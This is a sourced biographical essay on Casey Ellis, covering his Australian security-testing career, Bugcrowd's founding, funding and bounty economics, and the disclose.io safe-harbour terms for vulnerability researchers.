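# Casey Ellis: from Australian penetration tester to Bugcrowd founder and commentator on AI security

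## Security testing in Australia before Bugcrowd, 2001–2012

Casey Ellis is an Australian security practitioner who founded Bugcrowd, a company through which organisations pay outside hackers to find flaws in their systems. He also co-founded disclose.io, a project to legally protect people who report such flaws. Ellis sold conventional security testing in Sydney before deciding that it could not keep up with attackers, and he later applied the same reasoning to public policy and AI security. His career is of interest mainly as a long test of the idea that defenders do better when they invite strangers to attack them.

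Some terms first. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could use to do harm, and an exploit is a working method or piece of code that uses it. The established way to look for vulnerabilities is a penetration test, a paid and authorised attempt to break into a system, usually by a few testers who charge for their time. The client decides what the testers may attack, they work for an agreed number of days, and they write a report at the end whether or not they found anything serious. The investor Niki Scevak, in *The story of Bugcrowd, from Startmate to San Francisco*, put the price at $2,000 a day and complained that clients could not know whether the tester would be any good. (Scevak was writing for the accelerator that had backed Bugcrowd, so this is a competitor's view of the trade.)

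A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report, regardless of the time they spent. Ellis explained the usual rules in the Product Market Fit Show interview *He tested his pitch on Uber drivers*: the first person to report a flaw gets the money, and more severe flaws earn more. Later reports of the same flaw normally earn nothing. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a published channel and set of rules for reporting vulnerabilities to an organisation, with or without payment. All such schemes depend on triage, which means checking whether incoming reports are real, removing duplicates and deciding which matter most. Triage takes a lot of work when anyone on the internet can submit reports, but little in a penetration test, because two testers in one room know what they have already recorded.

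### Network IT, Vectra and ScriptRock

Ellis went to work almost straight from school. Wellfound's *Casey John Ellis*, a founder's profile with his own answers, lists six weeks of a science degree as his formal education. Stackforce's *Casey Ellis*, a copy of a professional profile, gives his first job as networking consultant at Network IT in Sutherland, New South Wales, from 2001 to 2006. His work there included repairs, network design, wireless audits and penetration tests. In Infosec Institute's *How to get started with bug bounties and finding vulnerabilities*, Ellis recalled that he began hacking things because clients asked him to, and only later realised that people did this for a living.

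In September 2006 Ellis moved to Vectra Corporation in Sydney as an information security specialist and account manager, a job that was half consulting and half sales. He told CyberPsych's *The Bounty Mindset* that he turned towards the business side on his wife's advice. iTnews' *Vectra scores Visa PCI chief* described Vectra as a security auditor and trainer. Much of its business concerned PCI DSS, the security standard that card companies impose on businesses that store customers' card details. Oracle's *ANZ Technology Kick Off Data Security and PCI DSS* (2008), a blog post written after a Vectra presentation in Sydney, warned that businesses which put off compliance risked fines from MasterCard or Visa and, at worst, losing the right to take cards.

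A merchant who buys a test for fear of a fine wants to pass it, and may be happy if the tester finds little. An entrepreneur Ellis worked for while learning to sell taught him never to sell security to people who only care about ticking the compliance box. That advice later influenced which customers he tried the Bugcrowd idea on, and this affects how much can be concluded from their answers.

The local market had many small firms. Someone on a mailing list for Australian network operators asked for a recommendation. In his reply, *Any recommendations for 3rd party penetration testing/security testing?*, the tester Patrick Webster (2012) listed twelve firms, including Vectra and his own, before naming larger companies such as IBM and Symantec. He said he knew most of the people behind them.

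In the copied profile, Ellis's job at Vectra lasts until February 2012. But Ellis told Infosec Institute that he left salaried employment in about 2008, when he set up a consulting company called Tall Poppy Group. He was unsure of the year and first said 2006. He may have continued working for Vectra part-time or under contract, but nothing in the profile confirms this or rules it out.

ScriptRock is harder still to place in Ellis's career. A speaker's biography from USENIX, a computing association, lists him as a former chief security officer of this Sydney start-up, but the career profile does not mention the job. He probably did hold it, since Bugcrowd's own early company page, Gust's *Bugcrowd Inc*, also includes it. ScriptRock made software for storing and testing server configurations and later became UpGuard, as Computerworld's *Security specialist UpGuard returns to Australia* (2017)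 reported. In August 2012 Delimiter (2012) wrote that three founders had set the company up over the past year. Neither Delimiter nor The Next Web (2012) names Ellis among them. The Gust page is undated, but it lists four Bugcrowd employees and a founding date of January 2013, so it is unlikely to be much later than that spring. This puts the job between about the middle of 2011 and early 2013. Ellis was also running his own business then, so he is unlikely to have been a full-time executive at ScriptRock.

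In March 2012, after Microsoft patched a serious vulnerability in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere, Ellis and a friend put up RDPCheck, a free website where business owners could scan their own connections. Sean (2012), in *Joe's Garage (SMB)*, a post on the security firm F-Secure's blog, cited an estimate of some five million exposed machines and Ellis's point that outside IT contractors often switch the feature on without telling the small-business owners they work for. Ellis had been that sort of contractor. Serg Belokamen, the platform lead on RDPCheck, became Bugcrowd's first technical co-founder.

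### White Label Security

Ellis started White Label Security in 2009. Many IT companies in Sydney had clients who would buy a penetration test from them, but no staff who could carry one out. Ellis found the testers, gave them a presence in Sydney, and let the IT companies sell the work under their own brands. Clients bought the test from a supplier they already knew and didn't need to have heard of White Label Security.

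Testers could work remotely through jump boxes, which are intermediate machines that control access to a client's network, and through remote proxies. The company also automated part of the reporting. Ellis still calls it more a services business than a platform. He matched people to jobs by hand, and revenue grew only as fast as the number of days he could sell. Scevak similarly describes Ellis and Belokamen working together in a small consulting firm, apparently this one, that sold their services by the day.

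The business made decent money, and Ellis has joked that he sometimes missed it once Bugcrowd was under way, because he had worked a lot less hard. Clients got their tests and resellers earned their margin, but attackers still had the same advantage as before. Ellis told A Product Market Fit Show that revenue and profit ought to be trailing indicators of having solved the problem you set out to solve, and he did not feel that he was solving it.

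### One tester against a crowd

Ellis has told the reasoning behind Bugcrowd many times with only small variations, and it comes apart into four steps.

1. Attackers are many. They differ in skill and motive, and what rewards them is getting in, however long that takes.
2. A hired tester is one person, or a few, with a fixed number of paid hours.
3. Many people who can hack would like to help but have no invitation to do so.
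4. Defenders should therefore recruit a crowd of their own.

Ellis gave Infosec Institute the example of two imaginary testers, Bob and Jane, who could be the best on the planet and would still eventually lose "because the math is wrong". He described the same problem to CyberPsych as "one versus infinity".

The first two steps are hard to dispute as description, though infinity is a sales exaggeration. Most organisations never face more than a small part of the world's attackers, and many of those attackers use the same few exploits. Some evidence supported the third step in 2011 and 2012. Hackers were reporting flaws unasked, and at some risk, since a pension fund had just served Webster with a legal notice for doing so. It was unclear how many more would come forward if invited.

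Ellis used to ask customers whether fifty people would outperform one for the same money. He believed they would, because of the maths. In a simple version, suppose each tester has a 5 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw, independently of the others. One tester will miss it 95 times in 100, while fifty testers will all miss it only about 8 times in 100, because 0.95 multiplied by itself fifty times is roughly 0.08. This difference explains why the pitch worked, although the premises are not enough to prove his conclusion.

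This calculation assumes, however, that the testers work independently. If all fifty run the same scanning tool and try the same tricks, they behave much like one tester, and they will miss any flaw that none of them knows how to look for. Ellis's argument therefore depends more on the crowd's variety than on its size. He does mention variety, but it is harder to promote in a sentence. The same calculation also shows a drawback. If each tester has an even chance of spotting an easy flaw, about twenty-five of the fifty will report it, one will get paid, and somebody will have to read the other twenty-four reports.

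In an early estimate in iTnews' *BugCrowd brings bounties to the masses*, Ellis reckoned that if 80 testers each spent half an hour on a $500 trial bounty, the client got forty hours of labour. At Scevak's rate of $2,000 a day, that would cost about $10,000. But eighty first half-hours are not equivalent to one working week, because everybody starts with the login page, and flaws that take two days of study to understand will not turn up in thirty minutes. The saving also comes largely from not paying people who found nothing or came second. Ellis replied at the time that many researchers took part for recreation and to learn.

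The first-finder rule does discourage duplication to some extent, because a hunter who expects others to search the obvious places first has a reason to look elsewhere. Ellis told CyberPsych that some of the better bounty hunters specialise in one class of flaw and think about where others are likely to have missed it. None of his accounts of the founding includes a figure for how far this offsets the duplication.

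Ellis once defended researchers by saying that "bug hunters don't make the bugs, they find the bugs", a line quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd*. Repairs fall to the client's engineers, who have other work and who, as Ellis says, did not build the product expecting it to be broken. A company that receives two hundred valid reports and fixes ten has learnt a lot but is only slightly safer. It may even be worse off if word of the other hundred and ninety gets out. Ellis offered customers a measure of critical vulnerabilities found per dollar, which is a sensible way to compare a bounty with a penetration test but doesn't count repairs. In a 2016 interview with FinSMEs he spoke of "efficiently fixing vulnerabilities", but he still gave a figure for vulnerabilities found, 53,000 for some 250 companies.

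None of this refutes the argument, because a defender cannot fix what nobody has found, and a varied crowd will very likely find things that two consultants miss in a week. But it leaves a weaker claim than "the math is wrong", namely that a crowd adds to the search and is worth paying for if the organisation can handle the results. Ellis seems to have ended up close to this view. He admits that the early pitch had an element of dismissing penetration tests altogether, but in an interview included in *Media Packet*, his archive of press and video appearances, he called bounties an evolution of penetration testing, not a replacement for it.

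### The objections, and a flight from Melbourne

Companies were already paying outsiders to find vulnerabilities before Bugcrowd. Google, Facebook and PayPal ran bounties and discussed them publicly, and iTnews also named Etsy. When the presenter of the Infosec Institute podcast called Bugcrowd the origin of the concept, Ellis corrected him and claimed only to have created the category of "intermediating" it, meaning standing between hackers and the organisations that want their help. Hewlett Packard's Zero Day Initiative was already a middleman of sorts, though, since it paid researchers for flaws in any company's products. Ellis said at the time that Bugcrowd would differ by running dedicated programmes on behalf of the company being tested.

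White Label Security's customers had heard of bug bounties through Google's publicity, and they asked Ellis what he thought of them. He asked why they weren't running one. The customers included one of Australia's two big retailers, the postal service and some much smaller technology firms, and he says they all gave much the same answers.

The biggest obstacle was fear. Customers assumed that anyone who could break into computers was a criminal to avoid, unless that person worked for them or for a testing firm they trusted. Ellis would answer that they already relied on such people, because the patches for their Windows machines came from outside researchers' reports. He overstated this, since Microsoft also finds flaws itself, but the Remote Desktop patch of March 2012 was a fair example. It fixed two vulnerabilities that had been reported privately to Microsoft.

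Other customers had practical objections. They didn't know how to pay a stranger in Uzbekistan or settle a disagreement with one across a language barrier, and their security staff were already overwhelmed. Ellis recalls that when he suggested they simply put up a web page and open an inbox, they asked how on earth they were supposed to manage all that. They had anticipated the recipient's side of the duplication problem before receiving any reports.

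On the flight home to Sydney after several of these conversations in Melbourne, Ellis noticed how short the list was. An intermediary company could handle every item on it for everybody by vouching for the hackers, paying them, and doing the triage. He made notes, on a napkin according to company legend but in a Moleskine notebook according to Ellis. He thought of the name Bugcrowd and hurried home to register the domain and the Twitter handle. He dates the beginnings of the idea to 2011 and the company to 2012.

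The conversations had an obvious weakness as market research, which Ellis has more or less conceded. He had picked these customers over several years because they cared about security for its own sake, and he asked them a series of questions to which the answer was bound to be yes. Their objections are better evidence than their enthusiasm because the objections were unprompted. Ellis told StartupSmart in 2013 that at least half of the founders' assumptions had probably been wrong and that they needed to find out which half before building anything. He kept White Label Security open until Bugcrowd had won a place in the Startmate accelerator, and reckoned that if Bugcrowd failed he could get a consulting job at one of the big accounting firms, though he would probably hate it.

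## Founding and running Bugcrowd, 2012–2026

In a 2017 Bugcrowd post, Ellis dates the flight from Melbourne to 1 September 2012. Back in Sydney, he first had to find out whether hackers would take part, so he advertised for them on social media. He remembers about 5,000 signing up within a month or two. That figure is probably too high, unless it includes every email address he collected, because iTnews reported just over 800 testers in early 2013 and the company claimed only about 3,000 that September.

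Bugcrowd had no software of its own yet, so Ellis emailed the crowd through MailChimp, a newsletter service, and collected their reports through Wufoo, a tool for building web forms. He told A Product Market Fit Show that he chose these tools because he expected to keep changing the form as he learnt what a useful report had to contain. The setup was cheap and quick to change, but it left details of unrepaired flaws in an ordinary form service, and Ellis concedes that it was "not super secure".

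### The first bounties

In the first version of the service, the client set the prizes. The most complex flaw won the top prize, and other important flaws took second and third. As is usual in bug bounties, only the first person to report a flaw could win a prize for it. Every valid report also earned its sender points, called kudos, and a client could restrict a test to people who already had some. Bugcrowd routed the testing through its own servers so that clients could tell its testers from real attackers. It also offered to triage the reports.

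Kudos cost the client nothing but had some value to the people who earned them. According to a later Bugcrowd post, the company's second bounty paid only kudos. In an account SmartCompany published in 2014, Scevak described reputation as the second idea behind the company, after paying for results. Bugcrowd could check whether a tester was any good, and the tester could use that record to win consulting work.

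The first trial bounty had a pool of $500. Its target was Twoodleloo, a Twitter application that Ellis had built for the trial, and he recalls that the testers "completely destroyed" it. The trial showed that about 80 people would take part for very little money, which was what Ellis most needed to know. Because the target was purpose-built, the trial didn't test how a crowd would do against a product that someone had tried hard to secure.

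Ellis based his estimate of 40 hours of labour on this trial. A consultant would charge $10,000 for those hours, twenty times the $500 prize pool. The estimate is based on a guess that each of the 80 testers spent half an hour. Shared equally, the pool would have paid them $12.50 an hour, but prizes go to a few people and most of the testers presumably earned nothing. The total also includes duplicated work that didn't benefit the client. If half the time went on flaws that somebody else had already reported, the client got 20 useful hours. The total excludes the time Ellis spent reading the reports.

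By September 2013 a Bugcrowd test cost around $10,000, according to iTnews' *Sydney's Bugcrowd raises $1.6 million*, which is what the consultant in Ellis's calculation would have charged for the week. The twentyfold saving therefore applied only to the demonstration. Paying clients got a larger and more varied group of testers for roughly the price of a conventional test, which was still a reasonable offer and the one Ellis had made to his White Label Security customers.

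Bugcrowd's own income came from a fee for using the platform. With a few exceptions it took no cut of the bounties, so it had no direct reason to push awards up. But an extra report cost Bugcrowd labour whether or not it brought in any money. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, explains that the company designed its triage queues so that they would almost never dismiss a real vulnerability. Every plausible report therefore got the attention of a skilled person, who might need an hour to establish that there was nothing in it. Forty such reports would use up as much labour as Ellis credited to the entire Twoodleloo crowd. (He now accepts part of the blame for an industry that competes on volume.)

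Ellis spent time with the founders of other online marketplaces, including 99designs and Upwork, to learn how such businesses grow. He noticed that, unlike eBay's users, who want the goods, Bugcrowd's customers would rather have no vulnerabilities to pay for. He doubted that signing up more hackers and clients would be enough to protect the company from rivals. Bugcrowd therefore began collecting data on its researchers to send each of them to the programmes where they were most likely to find vulnerabilities.

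### Startmate and the move to San Francisco

In January 2013, Ellis and Belokamen were accepted by Startmate, a Sydney accelerator that gives new companies a little money and a few months of mentoring, which is why some sources date the launch to that month. Ellis and the company count from the idea and the first bounties in 2012. Ellis remembers working alone for about six months before he brought Belokamen in, though it was closer to four if he began with the September flight.

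Paladin Capital Group's *Bugcrowd announces $1.6M seed round, US HQ* (2013), which announced the first investment round, says the two founders met at Startmate. This must be a mistake. Belokamen had worked on RDPCheck in March 2012, and both Ellis and Scevak describe the founders as colleagues from the earlier consulting business. One of the investors in the same announcement also speaks of them entering Startmate together. Whoever wrote it may have been thinking of Chris Raethke, who was in the same Startmate intake with a different company and joined Bugcrowd after that company failed.

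Startmate invested about $50,000 in Bugcrowd, enough to last four and a half or five months. Ellis valued its mentors, some of whom had built businesses outside Australia, and the discipline of having to fit everything he wanted to say about the future of security into three minutes. He had already decided that Bugcrowd should be in Silicon Valley, where he expected to find customers, capital and people who understood the product.

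Ellis arrived in the United States in April 2013. His technical co-founder wrote the first version of the platform on the flight over. At a meetup soon afterwards, Ellis nervously asked Facebook's chief security officer if he could email him occasionally, and the officer invited him to come in that Wednesday. Ellis told SmartCompany that he would have flown from Sydney for that meeting alone. US visa terms limited his stay to 90 days, so he soon returned to Sydney and ran the American company from there while looking for a way to emigrate.

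The move also broke up the original partnership, because Belokamen chose to stay in Australia and left the company. Scevak gives no date for Belokamen's departure, but the September 2013 announcement still lists him as a founder and Raethke as vice-president of engineering. Ellis calls Raethke the third co-founder and remembers him joining midway through the accelerator, so the two engineers probably overlapped.

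### The pitch for investors and the pitch for customers

Ellis says he had commitments of $1.6 million from Australia before he flew out. He wanted American institutions to invest as well, and Startmate's mentors introduced him to several of the best-known firms. He failed to persuade any of the first five or six.

He has explained this in two ways. In the SmartCompany interview he said that Australians undersell themselves, and that he felt like a fraud when he took advice to be loud and boastful. On the podcast he blamed the pitch, which had presented Bugcrowd as a sausage machine. Investors would put money in, he would turn the handle, and more sausages would come out. Australian investors liked that, but the Americans concluded that a founder who had everything worked out after six months wasn't aiming high enough. The second explanation is more convincing because it accounts for what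 he changed. A fund that needs a few enormous successes has little reason to invest in a cheaper penetration test, however confidently the founder pitches it.

After one of these meetings, Ellis drove back to Oakland furious with the investors. Then it occurred to him that judging such ideas was their job and that he might not have been listening. He spent about a month rebuilding the pitch. The new version presented crowdsourced security, in which a large pool of outside researchers does the testing through a platform, as a permanent change in how people would do security work. He practised it on Uber drivers, with a 30-second limit and no jargon, and considered it a success if the driver wanted to know more.

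To show the size of the market, Ellis could cite a million unfilled security jobs at about $120,000 a year each, or $120 billion a year in total. He calls this method coarse and says he didn't rely on it much. He was right not to, because many of those jobs consist of running defences day after day, and companies can't hand that work to strangers paid for each flaw they find.

The September announcement puts the seed round at $1.6 million, from Icon Venture Partners, Paladin Capital Group, Square Peg Capital and some individuals. Ellis remembers a total of $2 million and more demand than he could accept. Later additions might explain the higher total. *Startup created over beers and laksa in Sydney closes a $19 million*, Sadler's article on the 2016 round, gives $1.3 million without citing a source. The announcement is the better source for what the company closed in 2013.

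Ellis found it easiest to sell customers $50,000 worth of penetration testing by twenty people instead of one. He reasoned that any manager who wants to buy something must eventually talk to the finance chief, who will look for an existing budget line, and companies had one for penetration tests but not for bug bounties. For the first few years, he therefore sold many customers a better penetration test, although the pitch that finally won over investors was that Bugcrowd was much more than that.

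This wasn't necessarily inconsistent, since a company can enter a market by drawing on customers' existing budgets and then change what they buy. But the company kept selling the old product. Bugcrowd (2024) reported that its penetration-testing service had grown by nearly 100 per cent in a year, compared with a little over 40 per cent for the whole business. Two years later, according to the title of SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026), it added a version in which AI agents test continuously.

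Google was the most surprising early client, since it already ran a bounty of its own. A friend who advised the company told Ellis simply to ask, and within four or five months of starting he had a deal for a focused test of one product that Google was about to release. Bugcrowd could not say much about it publicly but did mention it to investors. By September 2013 its clients also included the retailer Coles Myer and the Dutch bank Rabobank. (Rabobank's presence makes it hard to accept the description of Western Union, in Ellis's career profile, as the first major financial institution to adopt the model.)

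Ellis spent much of Bugcrowd's first two or three years persuading companies that hackers could be helpful. Finding hackers was easier, because he belonged to their community and they trusted him. At one large American security conference, when Bugcrowd had seven staff and no stand, he gave away 500 T-shirts reading "my other computer is your computer", and by the end of the week the company looked as if it employed a hundred people.

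### Growth and HackerOne

Ellis recalls bookings of $1 million in the first year, $3 million in the second and a little over $7 million in the third. He thinks the company properly found its market in 2016, helped by the Pentagon's decision to run a bounty. Blackbird Ventures, an Australian fund that Scevak had co-founded, led an investment round that year. Hackett (2018) reported the next round in *Bug Bounty Startup Bugcrowd Raises $26 Million*. Its investors included First State Super, the pension fund that had once threatened Webster. SecurityWeek's *Bugcrowd Raises $102 Million* covers the 2020 round and the much larger 2024 round, which the American firm General Catalyst led.

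| Date | New funding | Total raised | Researchers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2013 | about $50,000 | | over 800 | A Product Market Fit Show; iTnews |
| September 2013 | $1.6m | | over 3,000 | Paladin Capital Group |
| 2016 | $15m | $24m | 27,000 | Sadler |
| March 2018 | $26m | just over $50m | | Hackett |
| 2020 | $30m | over $80m | | SecurityWeek |
| February 2024 | $102m | over $180m | | Bugcrowd; A Product Market Fit Show |

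The funding figures agree with one another, but the valuations are less certain. Hackett cited data from PitchBook, which tracks private investments, that valued Bugcrowd at $115 million in 2018, including the new money. Ellis's Stackforce profile lists a valuation of more than $1 billion for 2024, but the company's announcement of that year's round didn't give one.

The number of researchers reached 60,000 in August 2017. By 2024 it was more than half a million, according to ITPro's *Bugcrowd eyes global expansion after securing $102 million in strategic growth funding*. In a Bugcrowd post marking seven years since the first bounty, Ellis wrote that the platform had hundreds of thousands of hackers and had just paid out a record $1.6 million in a month, to about 550 of them. That is an average of about $2,900 each. Even if the platform had only 200,000 hackers, about one in 360 got paid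 that month. Clients benefit from having a large pool to choose from, but most of these researchers are not hunting for flaws in any given month.

In its 2024 announcement, Bugcrowd said that customers had found almost 23,000 high-impact vulnerabilities through its platform in the previous year, and that this had helped prevent up to $100 billion in potential breach costs. The upper figure works out to about $4.3 million per vulnerability, close to the average cost of a data breach in the IBM report that Bugcrowd used. The calculation appears to assume that every vulnerability would otherwise have led to a breach of average cost. Many would never have led to a breach, and the announcement does not include the number that customers fixed.

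Bugcrowd's main competitor was HackerOne, a similar company that a group of Dutch hackers founded in the same year, 2012. By November 2015 HackerOne had raised about $34 million, according to Fortune (2015), while Bugcrowd had raised about $9 million. HackerOne had also just hired Mårten Mickos, who had previously run the database company MySQL, as chief executive. Ellis says Bugcrowd's growth slowed a little once competitors arrived and the company had to work out whether its way of selling was profitable and repeatable.

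In *Top Hackers-For-Hire Startup Names New CEO*, Hackett (2017) compared HackerOne and Bugcrowd to McDonald's and Burger King, respectively. Bugcrowd's next chief executive said the company had created the market for crowdsourced security testing. Bugcrowd was among the first companies in that market, but HackerOne is just as old. In *Uprising in the Valley*, an oral history of bug bounties, Fisher credits both companies with helping to start the field's second wave of innovation.

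### From chief executive to founder

In August 2017 Ellis became chairman and chief technology officer and handed the chief executive's job to Ashish Gupta, formerly chief marketing officer at the network company Infoblox. He told Hackett that the board had not forced him out and that he had been looking for a replacement for six months. He said he was proud of his work as chief executive, but it was "not what I'm absolutely passionate about", and he preferred engineering and product strategy to finances and personnel. In his post on the company's website, he said instead that a new chief executive would give Bugcrowd the best chance of expanding and winning its market.

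Ellis gave a less cheerful account on a podcast in about 2025. Asked whether Bugcrowd had ever been at risk of failing, he named 2017. He alluded to leadership decisions but, with the interview running out of time, didn't say which ones. It is therefore unclear whether he changed chief executives because the company was in trouble or whether the change contributed to its problems. Bugcrowd's staff had grown from around 35 to 110 in the year before the handover, which would strain most young companies, though Ellis has not named this as a cause.

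The two accounts are compatible, since a founder may prefer product work and also hand over in a bad year. But the 2017 statements were made when the company introduced a new chief executive, and the official release, Bugcrowd (2017), reported record adoption in the first half of the year. Nobody would have mentioned a fear of collapse then. Ellis now advises founders to keep asking whether they are the right person for the top job, and to worry if they become afraid of the question.

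His career profile lists him as chairman and chief technology officer until November 2023, with two US patents for crowdsourced vulnerability detection in that period. He then became chief strategy officer and kept a seat on the board. On the podcast, however, he linked this change to the arrival of Dave Gerry, who replaced Gupta as chief executive about five years after the 2017 handover, or around 2022. Ellis may have stayed on as chief technology officer for a year under Gerry, or one of the dates may be wrong. Paul Sagan, an adviser at General Catalyst, took over as board chair with the February 2024 investment.

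Ellis stepped back from running the business for health reasons, and from October 2024 he was a contracted adviser who attended board meetings as an observer. He advised on strategy and partnerships and wrote about policy and AI. This role ended in January 2026. His profile describes this as the end of his "operational roles", although he said on the podcast that he had already given up operating work. Bugcrowd's *An Experienced Leadership Team* now lists him only as founder, with Trey Ford in charge of strategy, so biographies that still call Ellis an adviser to the company are out of date.

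## disclose.io and the legal position of security researchers

In September 2011 Patrick Webster, a Sydney penetration tester, followed a link to his pension statement, raised a number in the web address by one, and saw a former colleague's statement. Gray explains in *NSW cops quiz Aussie security researcher* that the website of his fund, First State Superannuation, required members to log in but didn't check that the statement they requested was their own, so any of its 770,000 members could have done the same.

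Webster reported the flaw within a day to Pillar Administration, the company that ran the site. He also sent a short script that stepped through the numbers and downloaded statements, so that Pillar's staff could see the problem for themselves. Pillar thanked him and fixed it within 24 hours. About three weeks later two police officers turned up at his door at around nine in the evening. (He had spent much of his career working in information security for the same police force.)

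The fund's lawyers then wrote to Webster. According to iTnews' *Security researcher threatened with vulnerability repair bill*, they acknowledged that he had reported the flaw in good faith, but warned that his access might be a crime under state law and a breach of the website's terms. They demanded that he delete the data and let Pillar's staff inspect his computer, and said the fund could bill him for its costs. Webster told Gray, in *First State Superannuation threatens researcher*, that he had run the script while making a cup of tea and had deleted everything in September.

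The fund soon backed down. In iTnews' *First State Super drops Webster legal threats*, it said it appreciated the disclosure and had gone to the police to make sure any copies were destroyed. The fund's methods were unreasonable, but it had good reason to worry about copies. The privacy regulator found in OAIC's *First State Super Trustee Corporation own motion investigation report* (2012) that 568 statements had been downloaded, with names, addresses and account balances. But the regulator also held that the fund had broken privacy law by failing to protect its members' data. More than 200 earlier security tests had covered only a sample of the system and missed the flaw that Webster found by changing a digit.

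Computer-misuse laws depend heavily on permission. A hired tester and a thief may type the same commands, and the main legal difference is that the tester has permission. Webster had permission to read only his own statement. Gray argued that a site that serves a document without checking authorisation has in effect published it, while the lawyers called the same act unauthorised access. Nobody tested either view in court. Webster's good intentions gave the fund a reason not to take action against him, but did not clearly prevent it from doing so.

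His case was not isolated. iTnews' *Legal threats for unauthorised security tests on the rise* cited sources who knew of as many as a dozen similar disputes in three years. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the government on internet policy, surveyed 414 researchers in 2015. Elazari, a legal scholar who studied bug-bounty contracts, quotes its finding that 60 per cent named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. This figure measures fear of legal action, which can be high even where lawsuits are rare, but that fear can still stop researchers from reporting flaws.

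By the time First State Super invested in Bugcrowd in 2018, Ellis was using the case as his example of disclosure going wrong. He told Hackett that disclosure is "an inherently threatening process" for an organisation with no policy and no practice in dealing with hackers. He proposed settling the terms before anyone found a vulnerability.

### Three founding dates

Ellis's biographies give different dates for when he co-founded disclose.io. Dark Reading's says 2014, while Dataversity's *Casey Ellis, CTO, Chairman, and Founder, Bugcrowd* says 2016. The project's own history, *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), dates the launch to August 2018 and warns readers to keep the 2014 claim separate from the evidence.

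Chris Raethke put the first version of a Bugcrowd template online on 23 July 2014, and Bugcrowd announced it the next day as a framework developed with Jim Denaro, a lawyer at the firm CipherLaw. It already included a promise not to pursue or support legal action against researchers who followed its rules. By December 2015 somebody was using the disclose.io web address for a community guide to reporting vulnerabilities. It is unclear from the history who ran the site, and the timeline doesn't cover 2016.

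Bugcrowd and Amit Elazari, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, launched the present project on 2 August 2018 (Bugcrowd, 2018). They combined the 2014 template with Elazari's standard clauses and with wording that the file-storage company Dropbox had published that March. The project now lists Ellis, Elazari and Chloé Messdaghi as its founding members. So 2014 is a fair date for the earliest text and 2018 for disclose.io.

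Bugcrowd's early template promised only that the company using it would not sue. Dropbox went further and declared that research within its rules was "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. A promise not to sue covers only the company that makes it, while authorization also bears on whether an offence took place at all, so it may help a researcher against people who made no such promise.

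### What the terms promise

disclose.io gives away policy wording that an organisation can copy, fill in and publish. The core is a safe harbour, which is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. The standard clause, published as *Safe Harbor*, describes research under the policy in four ways:

1. It is authorised under anti-hacking laws, and the organisation will not start or support legal action over accidental violations made in good faith.
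2. It is authorised under anti-circumvention laws, which forbid breaking technical locks on software and other copyrighted works, and the organisation will bring no claim over such a lock.
3. It is exempt, on a limited basis, from any terms of service that would get in the way of the research.
4. It is lawful, helpful to the security of the internet, and conducted in good faith.

The third statement deals with terms of use that forbid security testing. Many companies require every user to accept such terms, and the lawyers for Webster's fund relied on them when they threatened to recover costs.

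In return, researchers must test only the systems that the policy lists, report flaws promptly through the official channel, and allow a reasonable time for repairs before publishing. They must avoid invading people's privacy, disrupting systems or destroying data, and they must not extort anyone. If a flaw exposes data, they may look at only the minimum needed to prove the flaw, and if they encounter personal information, they must stop and report at once. The organisation promises to reply, to keep the researcher informed and to work on a repair, but only "within our operational constraints", which gives it wide discretion.

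These rules would have only partly protected Webster. Changing one digit and reporting the result fits them well, but running a script that collected hundreds of strangers' statements probably does not, because one statement was enough to prove the flaw and he ran the script deliberately. A fund with this policy would have had a way to receive his report and known roughly how to handle it, but it could still have refused him safe harbour without breaking its promise.

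In Delinea's *Responsible Disclosure Programs with Katie Moussouris and Casey Ellis*, a 2020 interview, Ellis made fun of policies that forbid taking any data and then ask for clear proof. He also said there was no established standard for how much a researcher may copy. The template's "minimum required" rule is sensible, but the organisation is the first to decide what the minimum was.

The clause is also explicitly limited to legal claims that the organisation controls, and it doesn't bind independent third parties. These include prosecutors and, if a company's website runs on somebody else's servers, the owner of those servers. If a third party takes action, the organisation will make it known that the researcher complied with the policy. That could matter a good deal in a case about authorisation, but it doesn't cover the researcher's legal fees.

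Even a signed contract does not always protect testers from arrest. Ellis and Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, recalled testers who were arrested after a client hired them to break into a courthouse. According to Moussouris, one branch of government thought it had the authority to permit the test, and another disagreed.

Ellis described the terms to The Daily Swig in 2018 as "a stopgap" until the law caught up, and in the Delinea interview he said they mainly address civil claims. He also argued that an organisation that has written down what it allows is less likely to go after a researcher by mistake. This is plausible, but organisations willing to adopt such a policy were probably friendlier to researchers in the first place.

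Adoption grew mostly through Bugcrowd. About 18 companies had suitable safe harbour language at the launch. Bugcrowd then made safe harbour the default for new programmes, let customers opt out, and reported that almost all new customers kept it. Because few people change defaults, this probably protected more researchers than persuasion would have. HackerOne introduced its own standard safe harbour in 2022.

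disclose.io also keeps a public directory of disclosure programmes and bounties. It listed 426 organisations in December 2018. In November 2020 it jumped from 981 entries to 3,524 in one update, because a program had automatically imported every organisation with a security.txt file, a small file that tells people where to report flaws. *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* points out that these were not 2,543 new adoptions. Such a file gives a researcher an address to write to, and permission to test is a separate matter. The project therefore grades policies, and reserves "full" safe harbour for those that make all four statements.

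### Who decides when a flaw becomes public

Publishing is the one strong way for a researcher to apply pressure when a report goes unanswered, but bounty platforms often take that option away. In January 2019 Adrian Bednarek reported a flaw in the password manager LastPass through Bugcrowd, and learnt that somebody else had already reported it and it still hadn't been fixed. He told a journalist about the flaw, and Bugcrowd closed his account the day after he spoke to The Washington Post, according to CyberScoop's *Password manager report gets researcher booted from Bugcrowd*.

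LastPass released a patch on the day the research came out. The flaw affected an old Windows application that accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of use, so the risk to the public was small. Bednarek admitted that he had broken the rules but thought them too broad. Bugcrowd's security chief replied that the company was open to suggestions and to discussing his reinstatement. The first-finder rule made Bednarek's position worse because he had earned nothing for his report and still had to keep quiet about it.

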